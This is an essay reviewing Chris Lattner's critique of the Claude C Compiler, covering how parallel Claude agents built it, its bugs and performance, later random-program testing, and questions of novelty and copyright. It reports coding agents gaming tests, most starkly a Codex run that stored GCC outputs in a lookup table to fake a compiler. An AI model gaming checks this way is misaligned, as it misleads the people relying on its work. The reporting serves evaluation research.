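# Chris Lattner's essay on the Claude C Compiler and the future of software

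## The compiler that Claude agents wrote, and why Lattner reviewed it

The American software engineer Chris Lattner published his essay *The Claude C Compiler* on 18 February 2026 on the website of Modular, the AI software company he then ran. The essay reviews the Claude C Compiler (CCC), which was written by a team of AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and CCC does this for the programming language C. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, run programs and act on the results. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced the compiler on 5 February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where he reported that it could build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

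Lattner read the code and its history and drew conclusions about AI-written software, invention, copyright and the work of programmers. He calls CCC "real progress, a milestone for the industry", but he doesn't see it as a sign of the end times or think it truly revolutionary that AI can build a C compiler. He compares it to a competent textbook implementation, the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and says its flaws suggest that the agents worked towards passing the tests.

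Lattner has the background to judge the compiler. He began LLVM in the early 2000s as a graduate student at the University of Illinois, with his supervisor Vikram Adve. LLVM is a set of reusable parts for building compilers for many languages and processors. Apple hired him in 2005 to bring it to production quality, and while there he started Clang, a C compiler built on LLVM. LLVM/Clang and the older GCC are now the two leading open-source families of C compilers. He also created Apple's programming language Swift, worked at Tesla, Google and the chip designer SiFive, and in 2022 co-founded Modular, which makes the language Mojo. Simon Willison (2026) introduced the essay in a blog entry, *22nd February 2026*, by remarking that Lattner knows more about C compilers than most.

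He was also a chief executive with an AI product to sell. The last part of the essay explains how he expects Modular's staff to adopt AI tools, and it ends with the company's mission and an invitation to apply for jobs. The chip maker Qualcomm (2026) has since bought Modular and made Lattner an executive vice president for AI software. His co-founder Tim Davis now heads the business, as Modular announced when the sale closed in July. This commercial interest matters more for Lattner's forecasts about programmers and companies than for his reading of the code, which anyone can check against the public repository.

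### From a line of C to a running program

To compile a line such as `y = x * 2 + 3 * 4;`, in which `x` and `y` are whole numbers, the compiler first splits the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful units (`y`, `=`, `x`, `*` and so on). A parser then arranges the tokens in a tree, with the assignment to `y` at the top, the addition below it, and the two multiplications below that, because C multiplies before it adds. The compiler also keeps a table of names that records what `x` and `y` are, so it can reject the line if C does not allow multiplication for that kind of value.

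Next the compiler rewrites the tree in its intermediate representation, or IR, the form on which it does most of its analysis. The line becomes a list of small steps:

```
t1 = x1 * 2
t2 = 3 * 4
y1 = t1 + t2
```

In static single assignment (SSA) form, each name receives a value only once. If the program changes `y` later, the compiler stores the new value in `y2` and leaves `y1` alone, so it is always clear which value a step depends on.

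The optimizer rewrites these steps so that the program runs faster without changing what it does. It replaces `3 * 4` with 12, so the finished program doesn't have to do that multiplication, and it can turn the multiplication by 2 into a faster shift of binary digits. Each kind of rewrite is called a "pass", and the repository's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists 15 of them. A code generator then chooses instructions for a particular processor. On a 64-bit x86 chip, the usual kind in PCs and servers, one instruction can compute x + x + 12, while ARM and RISC-V chips typically need two. CCC has a separate code generator for each of these three, and a fourth for 32-bit x86.

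The remaining work is more routine. An assembler turns the instructions from text into bytes. A linker joins those bytes with bytes from the program's other files and from libraries, and fills in the addresses one part needs to call another. GCC itself leaves both jobs to separate programs.

Lattner regards compilers as a revealing test of AI because they combine formal language design, large-scale architecture, tight performance limits and a very strict standard of correctness. He argues that compilers, unlike most applications, cannot tolerate bugs. If the optimizer in the example replaced `3 * 4` with 13, an error called a miscompilation, the compiler would give no warning, and every program with that line would compute wrong answers. The layers also depend on one another, so the optimizer, for instance, relies on every name in the IR having a single value. Earlier AI tools wrote functions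 and short scripts, which rarely involve such dependence. Lattner was impressed that the agents writing CCC kept a whole system coherent while they worked through a long series of failing tests.

He also thinks compilers suit AI unusually well. Their builders have settled on layered designs, consistent names and passes that fit together, and the feedback is clear because the compiled program either works or does not. This limits how far the result applies to other software. One reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News could hardly think of anything with a more formal specification, more published source code and more public tests than a C compiler, and doubted that people building a new product could supply a tenth of that guidance. Another reader argued that the C standard is neither formal nor precise, and that anyone who thinks otherwise should try writing a compiler from it alone.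 If that is right, the existing tests and compilers mattered even more.

### Sixteen agents in a loop

Carlini wanted to find out how far agents could get without a person directing them. A coding assistant normally solves part of a long problem, then stops and waits for an answer or a new request. To avoid this, he wrote a shell script of a few lines that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. The prompt told Claude what to build and asked it to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and carry on until the result was perfect. Claude had no way to declare the work finished, although one agent accidentally stopped the loop by killing both the script and itself.

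Sixteen of these loops ran at once. Each had its own container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and all of them shared one repository in git, the standard tool for storing and merging versions of code. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. This file served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronization forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock. The loop then opened a new session in a fresh container.

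No agent directed the others, and Carlini gave them no other way to communicate. Each agent usually picked what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. A new session began with no memory of the previous one, so he had the agents keep long README files and progress notes.

Some agents had standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement code that already exists elsewhere in a codebase. Another worked on the compiler's speed, and a third on the efficiency of the programs it produced. A fourth critiqued the design as an expert in Rust, the language CCC is written in, would and restructured the code. A fifth worked on documentation.

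Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He gathered test suites (fixed collections of programs with known correct results), wrote build scripts for open-source packages, and designed new tests as he noticed new kinds of mistake. He also designed the test output to suit a model's weaknesses. The test script printed only a few lines, since pages of output would crowd out the text a model needs for its work, and it put each error and its reason on one line so that a simple search would find them. Claude cannot tell the time and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something, but the samples varied between agents and together covered all the files.

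While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the language Lua. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because compiling it is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

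Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and only the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it broke, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the faulty ones. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took further systematic elimination.

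### What two weeks and $20,000 bought

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and wrote 140 million. The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, so the agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line, though much of that output presumably went into commands, notes and failed attempts. Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

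CCC passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, which are deliberately awkward programs. It could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V, and it compiled the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, among others. Carlini had given each Claude 4 model the same task. The early ones barely managed a functional compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could build Linux. An engineer who had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build Linux called it a "really cool project" on Hacker News, and named the correctness and speed of the compiled code as the next milestones.

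Carlini listed the compiler's limitations, including one that affects Linux on x86. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the Linux code for that mode can be no larger than 32 kilobytes. CCC's version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that code, and Carlini writes that Claude "cheats" here. ARM and RISC-V have no such stage. A Hacker News reader who tried to build Linux 6.9 with CCC succeeded for RISC-V but got many errors for 64-bit x86, some of them in this start-up code.

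The agents wrote the assembler and linker last, and both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video. (Anthropic says a later version uses built-in ones by default.) CCC could build many projects but not all, and he did not consider it a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. Even with all optimizations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimizations off. He rated the Rust code as reasonable but far below an expert's. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities. He also called it a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it, but many readers rejected that label.

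### How much came from the human

A person wrote only one paragraph of the compiler's README. In it, Anthropic says that Claude wrote all the code and the rest of the documentation, and that the human role was to write test cases Claude had to pass. Nobody debugged the code with Claude or gave it feedback on quality, so Anthropic advises people not to use the compiler.

Carlini also chose the goal and a few features of the design. He asked for an optimizing compiler, written from scratch with no dependencies, that would be compatible with GCC, compile Linux, and be designed to support several kinds of processor. He specified an SSA intermediate representation, an important but conventional decision, and writes that he gave no detail on how to implement it.

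Some readers thought "autonomous" was too strong a word for the experiment. In InfoQ's news report, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, one critic points out that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests, build safeguards when agents broke each other's work, and find a solution when all sixteen were stuck on the same bug. On Hacker News, a reader asked the former Google engineer how much of that decade had gone into the tests that Claude only had to satisfy. These objections are fair, and they are compatible with Anthropic's account. The agents wrote and debugged the compiler themselves, but a person decided what counted as success and intervened when they got stuck.

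Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence commentary on the C standard, made a calculation that gives an idea of how much the tests contributed. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), on his blog Shape of Code, he counts 351 source files and assumes that a model gets any one file right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all of them right in one go is then 0.9^351, or about 1 in 10^16. If the work is split into groups of 11 files and each group is tested separately, a group comes out right with probability 0.9^11, about 31%, and 13 attempts at it give a 99% chance of at least one good version. The calculation is crude, since errors in different files are not independent and the agents repaired code more than they regenerated it. It also assumes a test that can identify the good version, which Carlini had to supply.

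In a blog post that Lattner cites, Pushpendre Rastogi studied the commit history, the record of every change to the code. Lattner says the post shows the agents gradually extending both the code and its test coverage. Lattner himself noticed that the first major commit set up the basic architecture more or less all at once. A reader on Hacker News credited the tests more than the team of agents, and guessed that one agent could have done the same job with tests this good. There is some support for this in the work on the kernel, where extra agents were useless until Carlini found a way to divide the task. But when there were hundreds of separate failures, sixteen agents could at least work on them at the same time.

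The prompts are harder to assess because Anthropic released the code and its history without them. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) suspects that they contain "an awful lot of detailed instructions" from somebody who knows compilers well. On his blog, he guesses that the team specified the interfaces between the compiler's phases. His evidence is that the README files, which average 560 lines, look like edited prompts, and that the lexer (which splits the text into tokens), the parser and the code generators have few comments. He thinks the prompts supplied templates for those parts, which need a lot of specific detail that books and papers seldom cover.

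Waldek Hebisch (2026) replied to Jones on the newsgroup comp.compilers. He had no inside information either, but he read the history differently. The first version was much smaller than the final one, and an earlier commit suggests that the initial task was only to compile a program that prints a number. The work then proceeded in many small steps, each aimed at particular tests. Hebisch thinks a model could manage such steps, but he presumes that the prompts drew on Carlini's experience with earlier models.

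Hebisch's reading is more likely. Carlini told the agents to write extensive README files, which could explain the files' length without a hidden specification, and he says he did not go into detail about the design. But we can't tell from the code how much a prompt contained. One Hacker News reader asked Anthropic to publish all the prompts and the roles of the agents, and Anthropic had not released the prompts when Jones wrote in late February.

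## What Lattner found in the code, and what later tests showed

Lattner found a conventional compiler in the repository, with the usual layers in the usual order. The first major commit already had this structure but contained only about 4,000 lines by Hebisch's count, a twenty-fifth of the final size, so the agents must have written most of the code later. Every major subsystem has what Lattner calls "pretty amazing design docs", though Anthropic warns in the README that the documentation may contain false claims.

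On Shape of Code, Jones also describes the source as surprisingly well organised, though with unusually deep chains of function calls. He tested the compiler on rarely used features of C, using examples from his book. It handled complex numbers, fiddly scoping rules and oddities of the preprocessor, the stage that inserts other files and expands abbreviations before parsing.

### Three flaws and a prediction

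Lattner learned most from the compiler's mistakes, which he took as signs that the agents had not built general abstractions as a human would. His essay gives three examples.

Lattner criticises the back end. He calls the code generator a "toy", finds the code generators for the different processors poorly organised, and objects that the optimizer reads assembly text back in when it should work on the IR. He presumably means the last stage of optimization, because CCC also has passes that work on the IR. There, a "peephole" optimizer scans the finished instructions a few lines at a time for wasteful sequences. Changes at this stage are risky because assembly code lacks the single-value names of SSA form and constantly reuses the processor's few registers, its fastest storage slots.

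John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, later found a bug of this kind. CCC tried to merge a comparison and a later conditional jump into one instruction, even when the code between them had loaded something else into the register. The jump then depended on the wrong value.

Lattner also thought the parser had poor error recovery and got some corner cases wrong. A programmer who forgets a semicolon on line 10 and misspells a name on line 50 wants to hear about both mistakes at once. A good parser reports the first mistake, skips to a safe point and continues parsing. An agent has no reason to build error recovery if its test suite contains only correct programs.

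His last example was system headers. The line `#include <stdio.h>` tells the compiler to insert a file from the operating system that declares functions such as `printf`. These files are much messier than ordinary application code. To Lattner, CCC appeared to hard-code whatever its tests need instead of parsing them. A compiler built that way would fail on programs that need anything else.

The first bug report on the repository, filed within hours of the release and titled "Hello world does not compile", seems to support his view. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post comparing the two compilers, reproduces the error messages. On a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, CCC could not compile the README's example because it could not find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`. These files come with a compiler, not with the operating system's C library, and CCC was looking for them in the wrong places.

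But the error messages point to lines 34 and 37 of `/usr/include/stdio.h`, so CCC had opened the system header and failed partway through it. In another comparison, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, CCC successfully expanded the headers of a short test program, though it produced 3,361 lines of output compared with GCC's 855. CCC may well hard-code some definitions, but it does read system headers, so Lattner's impression was at least partly wrong.

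Lattner rests his main conclusion on this example. He calls it the big problem and thinks it indicates that CCC "won't be able to generalize well beyond its test-suite", which the bug tracker appears to him to confirm. He extends the point to current AI systems in general, writing that they are excellent at assembling known techniques and optimizing towards measurable goals, but struggle with the open-ended generalization that production software requires.

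The prediction about CCC could mean that the released version often fails on unfamiliar programs, or that the agents had tailored the design so closely to the tests that nobody could make it handle C in general without rebuilding it. The words "won't be able to" suggest the second, stronger claim.

### What random programs revealed

A good way to test either claim is to give the compiler randomly generated programs. Regehr's group had made two tools for this, Csmith and YARPGen. Csmith writes a random but valid C program that prints a result. The tester compiles it with two compilers, or with one compiler at two settings, and runs both versions. If the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. YARPGen computes the correct output as it writes the program, so the tester doesn't need a second compiler.

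Even good compilers fail such tests occasionally. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 new bugs during three years of work with Csmith. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently generated wrong code. But CCC's failure rate was very high. It miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, according to a report on its GitHub page.

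Regehr saw these figures and connected YARPGen to CCC in a loop. Whenever CCC miscompiled a program, he used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines that still failed. One of the shrunken programs turns on a single line of C:

```
b = a / (long)3;
```

Here `a` holds 3,357,492,005 as an unsigned 32-bit number, which cannot be negative and can go up to about 4.3 billion. C converts it to 64 bits before the division, then drops the remainder of 2, leaving 1,119,164,001. The program combines this number with another variable using exclusive or and prints the result. The other variable starts at zero, which leaves the number unchanged, so the program should print 1119164001, but CCC's version did not.

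Regehr doesn't say which bug caused this, but one of those he lists fits. Division is slow, so compilers replace division by a fixed number with multiplication. To divide by 3, the usual shortcut multiplies by 1,431,655,766 and drops the last 32 binary digits, which amounts to dividing by slightly less than 3. This small error doesn't change the answer for numbers up to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number, but CCC wrongly treated many unsigned numbers as if they were within that limit. For 3,357,492,005, the shortcut gives 1,119,164,002, which is one too many.

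Regehr is not a Rust programmer, so he gave each shrunken program to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test for it. He gave no other guidance, though Codex could consult GCC and LLVM. He half expected clumsy patches that would make the compiler steadily worse, and was impressed that this didn't happen. Codex went badly wrong once, on a program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, and he discarded that attempt. After 11 fixes, he found no miscompilations in an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs or in a later run of about 200,000 Csmith programs.

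The Csmith result is the more striking of the two because Regehr had found all 11 bugs with a different generator, YARPGen. If Codex had merely patched CCC to suit particular test programs, the fixes would hardly have carried over to Csmith. At the original failure rate, CCC would have miscompiled nearly 28,000 of the 200,000 Csmith programs, but it had no failures. The true failure rate for programs of this kind is therefore probably below 1 in 67,000 (the usual 95% bound).

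The bugs were also similar. According to Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 came from confusing integers of different sizes, or signed integers with unsigned ones. Regehr says they are mostly mistakes that someone would make by implementing C without reading the standard carefully. A programmer can correct such local mistakes one at a time. Regehr points out that the agents could easily have produced a compiler "irrevocably specialized for its initial testing environment" instead. The strong version of Lattner's prediction is that they did, and the experiment counts heavily against it. The weaker version holds, because the released compiler did fail often on unfamiliar programs.

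A second compiler written by an agent behaved in much the same way. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, which a coding agent wrote under his supervision and checked against only a small set of benchmarks. In one test, random programs went through Axon's printer and then its parser, and all 13.8 million of them failed. After four small repairs, the next 18 million programs all passed. Axon needed 23 repairs in total, all made by agents. Rinard concludes that the original agent had left isolated defects but had not systematically fitted the compiler to its benchmarks. He cautions that Axon compiles a small language, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

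A clean run doesn't show that a compiler is free of bugs. Csmith once stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, but other methods then found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator can stop finding bugs while some remain, because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. Regehr expects CCC to have more bugs that his tools can't find. He chose not to read Codex's changes, so he can say only that they seem to work. He also doesn't report whether the repaired version still builds Linux, which matters because Carlini's agents kept breaking old features when they fixed bugs.

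Before these repairs, CCC's results on Linux itself were mixed. *CCC vs GCC* reports that the released compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of a standard x86 configuration without an error. The build then failed with 40,784 errors at the linking stage, because CCC had described some of the kernel's internal tables incorrectly. Carlini had reported a working build of the same kernel version, so success seems to have depended on the set-up, even for the program the agents worked hardest on.

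Regehr has a low opinion of CCC. He grants that many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, and recalls that a programmer who wrote a well-known C front end expected it to take two weeks and was still fixing bugs a year later. But he doesn't think his group ever found bugs this basic in GCC, and it found perhaps one or two in Clang, when Clang was very young. For people who work on production compilers, he writes, CCC "isn't even a useful prototype". He recommends Lattner's essay for a more nuanced view.

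### What the tests never asked for

Random generators of this kind write only valid programs, but a compiler must also reject invalid ones. Jones thinks failing to do so is CCC's main weakness. It accepted arithmetic on whole structures (groups of variables), which C forbids, and two declarations of the same name in the same scope. The parser's README says there is no type checking during parsing, and Jones comments that "no type checking" would be more accurate.

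*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness, using 46 tests of single C features and 299 tests that are normally hidden from the agents being studied. CCC passed 97.8% of the first group and 83.3% of the second. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures were among 61 tests with invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. CCC passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combine several features. Another 150 of the hidden tests came from GCC's torture suite, which the agents that built CCC had used to develop it, so those passes are weak evidence that it generalizes. The paper also describes CCC as built under continuous human supervision, which conflicts with Carlini's account but doesn't affect the scores.

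Jones blames the training data, which is mostly code that compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must catch. Zhao and colleagues blame the torture suite, which checks that correct programs give correct results but not that incorrect ones produce errors. The second explanation seems better, because Claude must have seen a great deal about C's error messages but the suite gave it no incentive to implement them. Jones himself points out that Anthropic could add existing free tests for these rules.

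Zhao and colleagues also asked other agents to write a C compiler, with far less time than Carlini's had. The median gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was 55 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for CCC. In one of the worst cases, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer, without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had earlier written a real compiler in the same run that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the surrounding search program kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

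The tests also barely covered speed. Carlini had already admitted that code compiled by CCC ran slower than code compiled by GCC with GCC's optimizations turned off. Jones found one reason. CCC contains code for common subexpression elimination, which means calculating a repeated expression such as `x * 2` once and reusing the answer. But when Jones looked at the machine code from a few tests, CCC had not done this. He remarks that writing an optimization and checking that it happens require very different prompts.

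CCC also makes poor use of registers. To add two numbers, it copies both from registers into memory and then loads them back. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* compares this with optimized GCC, which does the addition in a single instruction. CCC accepts the usual optimization settings, but *CCC vs GCC* reports that it produces exactly the same program at each of them.

Chips and Cheese, a website about processor hardware, published the broadest measurements in a satire called *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*. Written as a mock revolutionary pamphlet, it praises CCC for crushing bourgeois type systems and suggests processors of 20 to 30 GHz to make up for its slow code. Readers took it for an April Fools' joke, but the benchmarks are real. They cover the eight programs in the SPEC CPU2017 suite that use only C, run on recent Intel, AMD and Arm processors. CCC's versions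 lost more than 70% of their performance on average compared with GCC's, so a typical program took over three times as long. The smallest loss was just under 35%. Some programs executed more than ten times as many instructions. CCC's version of `502.gcc` crashed every time on the Arm chip and completed only some runs on the other two, which suggests that CCC miscompiled a real program.

*CCC vs GCC* reports a much larger slowdown in its SQLite benchmark. The version compiled with CCC gave correct answers but took over two hours, while the version compiled with unoptimized GCC took 10 seconds. One query accounts for nearly all of the difference, taking 7,432 seconds with CCC and 0.047 with GCC. The author attributes this to a small delay repeated over a billion steps, but a constant delay doesn't compound, and GCC's version couldn't have executed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The two versions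 were probably doing different amounts of work. CCC may have miscompiled SQLite in a way that made it use a less efficient method without changing its answers. The figures from Chips and Cheese are a better guide to ordinary programs.

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr returned to CCC and counted 34 miscompilation bugs that were easy to find. He argues that the agents would have avoided them if Carlini had included Csmith and YARPGen among the tests. To make the compiled programs faster, he would have counted the instructions each one executed and given the agents unoptimized GCC as a baseline. He admits that the benefit of this is speculation. There is some reason for caution, because when Zhao and colleagues showed agents more demanding tests for the C compiler task, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by 25 points. Regehr's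 experience with Codex is closer to CCC's situation, though, since Codex started from a compiler that already worked.

### Attempts since February

Anthropic does not appear to have published a rerun of the task with a later model. The nearest equivalent is *ACC* (Antigravity's C Compiler), which a developer built with Google's Antigravity agents. It is also written in Rust and targets the same four kinds of processor. It comes with seven standard headers, which should prevent the "hello world" failure. But the developer pair-programmed with the agents, so the project doesn't show what a newer model could do alone.

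*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tested whether agents could add optimizations to LLVM that human contributors had already written. None of the agents matched the human experts at making changes that were both correct and worthwhile. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

The habit Lattner noticed has lasted longer. In October, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of coding agents on building and improving other agents, and still found overfitting to the visible cases and code that looked complete but had little working behind it, much like the optimization Jones found in CCC. Agents are also poor at writing the tests that would expose such faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents written specifications of 165 applications and asked for a full test suite for each. The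 best agent's tests caught only 55% of deliberately planted faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. When the same agents wrote the applications, their programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

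## Whether the compiler contains anything new, and whether it copies

Lattner then makes a larger argument about whether AI systems can invent. He first observes that CCC contains no new abstraction, meaning a new way of representing a problem that makes it easier to handle, as SSA form once was. He writes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He recognised much of it from his own work. For example, CCC takes from LLVM the names of an IR instruction, GetElementPtr, which works out the address of an item inside an array or structure, and a pass, Mem2Reg, which turns variables held in memory into SSA values.

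He explains this by calling language models "distribution followers". They learn patterns from a vast body of existing work and produce solutions near its centre, so a model trained on decades of compilers writes a typical compiler. He says agents do well when success is measurable, because they can make a change, run the tests and try again. They can't develop a new abstraction this way, he argues, because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist" and the quality of a design is hard to measure. In his view, compilers advanced through conceptual leaps, such as new IRs, and through getting people to work together. He concludes that AI coding is another step in automation, one that makes implementation much less work and leaves invention to people.

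### What the lack of novelty shows

On the discussion site Tildes, one reader took the essay's passage on novelty to mean that some human thinking would remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Another, skybrian, replied that the project "wasn't trying to invent any new compiler techniques". This is a good objection, because Carlini set the language, asked for compatibility with GCC and specified SSA himself, so the agents didn't get to choose the IR's central abstraction. The tests rewarded correct output, so an agent that devised an unfamiliar IR would have gained nothing and might have broken a great deal. Human engineers with the same instructions would probably have built a conventional compiler too.

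Lattner still seems to be right about the code. The oddities Jones noticed are small, such as using 128-bit integers to calculate constants for a compiler that supports at most 64-bit integers. But the code is little evidence of what the agents could have done if Carlini had asked for something new.

Lattner's analogy with Shakespeare has a similar weakness. He suggests that models can write Shakespearean prose because Shakespeare occupies a dense region of their training data. But a model drafting a letter to a landlord doesn't write like Shakespeare unless someone asks it to. The request matters as much as the density of the data, and Carlini had asked for a compiler that behaved like GCC.

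Lattner also says his account closely matches the "Bitter Lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which he summarises as scalable methods rediscovering broadly successful structures. Sutton's 2019 essay instead argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken methods built on researchers' own understanding, in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition. CCC fits the lesson in one respect, since nobody hand-coded knowledge of compilers into Claude. But Sutton gives no reason to expect such systems to stay near the centre of human work, and he ends by calling for systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

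### An algorithm whose main ideas came from a model

A result published nine months after Lattner's essay is hard to reconcile with his picture of language models. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved an old problem about networks. Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. One simple method sorts the links by cost and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. Sorting makes this slower than linear time, in which doubling the number of links doubles the work. No algorithm can do fundamentally better than linear time, because it has to look at every link.

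In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came very close to a linear-time algorithm. The running time of his algorithm is proportional to the number of links multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. An algorithm from 1995 runs in linear time on average, but it relies on random choices, and nobody had found a linear-time algorithm without them. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his blog about theoretical computer science, writes that this had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife Dana spent about two years on it.

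Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas of their paper were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. This nearly reverses Lattner's division of labour. The new algorithm has little practical value because the factor it removes was already tiny, so the paper's importance lies almost entirely in its ideas.

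Someone defending Lattner could reply that the algorithm may combine known techniques, and so lie near the centre of existing work. This is hard to refute because he gives no way to measure distance from the centre. But experts had the same literature for decades without finding the combination. A standard that excludes combinations of known techniques would also exclude a good deal of human invention. In the same post, Aaronson describes two proofs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, of a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a quantity called the permanent. On his first reading, both contain a "highly nontrivial" compression step and finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Human mathematicians also mix old and new ideas in this way.

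Another result from that week is harder to explain as a product of consensus. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications by the method taught in school. Faster methods exist, and since the late 1960s researchers have tried to find the smallest possible exponent, known as ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2. OpenAI's models found a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and in November they proved that no method can have a smaller exponent, so ω is 9/4. A system confined to the centre of its field's collective experience would have had little reason to look for that answer.

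These results come from later models than the one that wrote CCC, so Lattner may have been right about the models available in February. But he presents the tendency as a general fact about modern language models, and it has turned out not to limit what they can produce.

His point about tests holds up better. Nobody had a test for the ideas in the spanning-tree paper before they existed, but experts can test the result by checking a proof that the algorithm is correct and always runs in linear time. An idea that leads to a valid proof has succeeded, even if nobody could have described it beforehand. Some compiler inventions also have goals that can be checked. For example, a new optimization has to make programs faster without changing what they do, and a tester can check both.

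Other inventions have no clear test of success. Much of LLVM's value comes from languages such as Swift and Rust, which use its parts but did not exist when Lattner began the project, so no test in the early 2000s could have measured it. In a more modest example from CCC, Carlini had no test for whether the agent that critiqued the design had improved it, and the code remained far below an expert's standard. Measurement can still capture part of good design, such as how easily someone can change the code later. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr found no more miscompilations in his random tests after 11 repairs, which is a rough indication of how easy CCC's code is to change.

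So Lattner's conclusion is too broad. AI systems have begun to invent where people can state a goal and check whether a result meets it, including on problems that experts had failed to solve. But people had posed the spanning-tree problem long before the model solved it, so the spanning-tree paper isn't evidence that a model could design something like LLVM, whose value depended on uses nobody had yet thought of.

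### Learning, translation and the clean room

Lattner writes that CCC looks so familiar because the code of LLVM and GCC was clearly in the training data, and Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Some people had criticised CCC for drawing on this earlier work. He finds that criticism "ridiculous", because he learned from GCC when he was building Clang.

This defence works well for learning from existing code but poorly for translating it. Copyright protects the particular way a programmer has written something, not the underlying ideas, so Lattner could study how GCC handles C and then write his own code. A translation normally counts as a derivative work, which requires permission from the owner of the original. GCC's licence gives that permission on condition that anyone who distributes a derivative work does so under the same licence, an arrangement known as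 copyleft. If Claude had literally translated large parts of GCC, Anthropic would have had to release the result under GCC's licence.

Lattner probably meant the word loosely. His evidence is that CCC uses LLVM's concepts and that its design documents show detailed knowledge of both compilers. Claude could have learned much of that from manuals, courses and papers. On Hacker News, logicprog, who has written tens of thousands of lines of Rust, argued that direct translation was unlikely because earlier C compilers were almost certainly not written in Rust. Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may use or change a piece of data force a different architecture on anything first written in C. logicprog thought Claude was more like someone who had taken a course on compilers and then built one. The argument works for the overall structure but is weaker for small pieces, such as a formula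 or a table of instructions, which a programmer can translate almost line by line.

Later in the essay, Lattner takes the problem of copying more seriously. He reports that observers have found standard headers and utility code in CCC that strongly resemble existing implementations, despite the claim of "clean room" development. He asks where learning ends and copying begins, and thinks systems that learn statistically from earlier work are hard to describe under current law.

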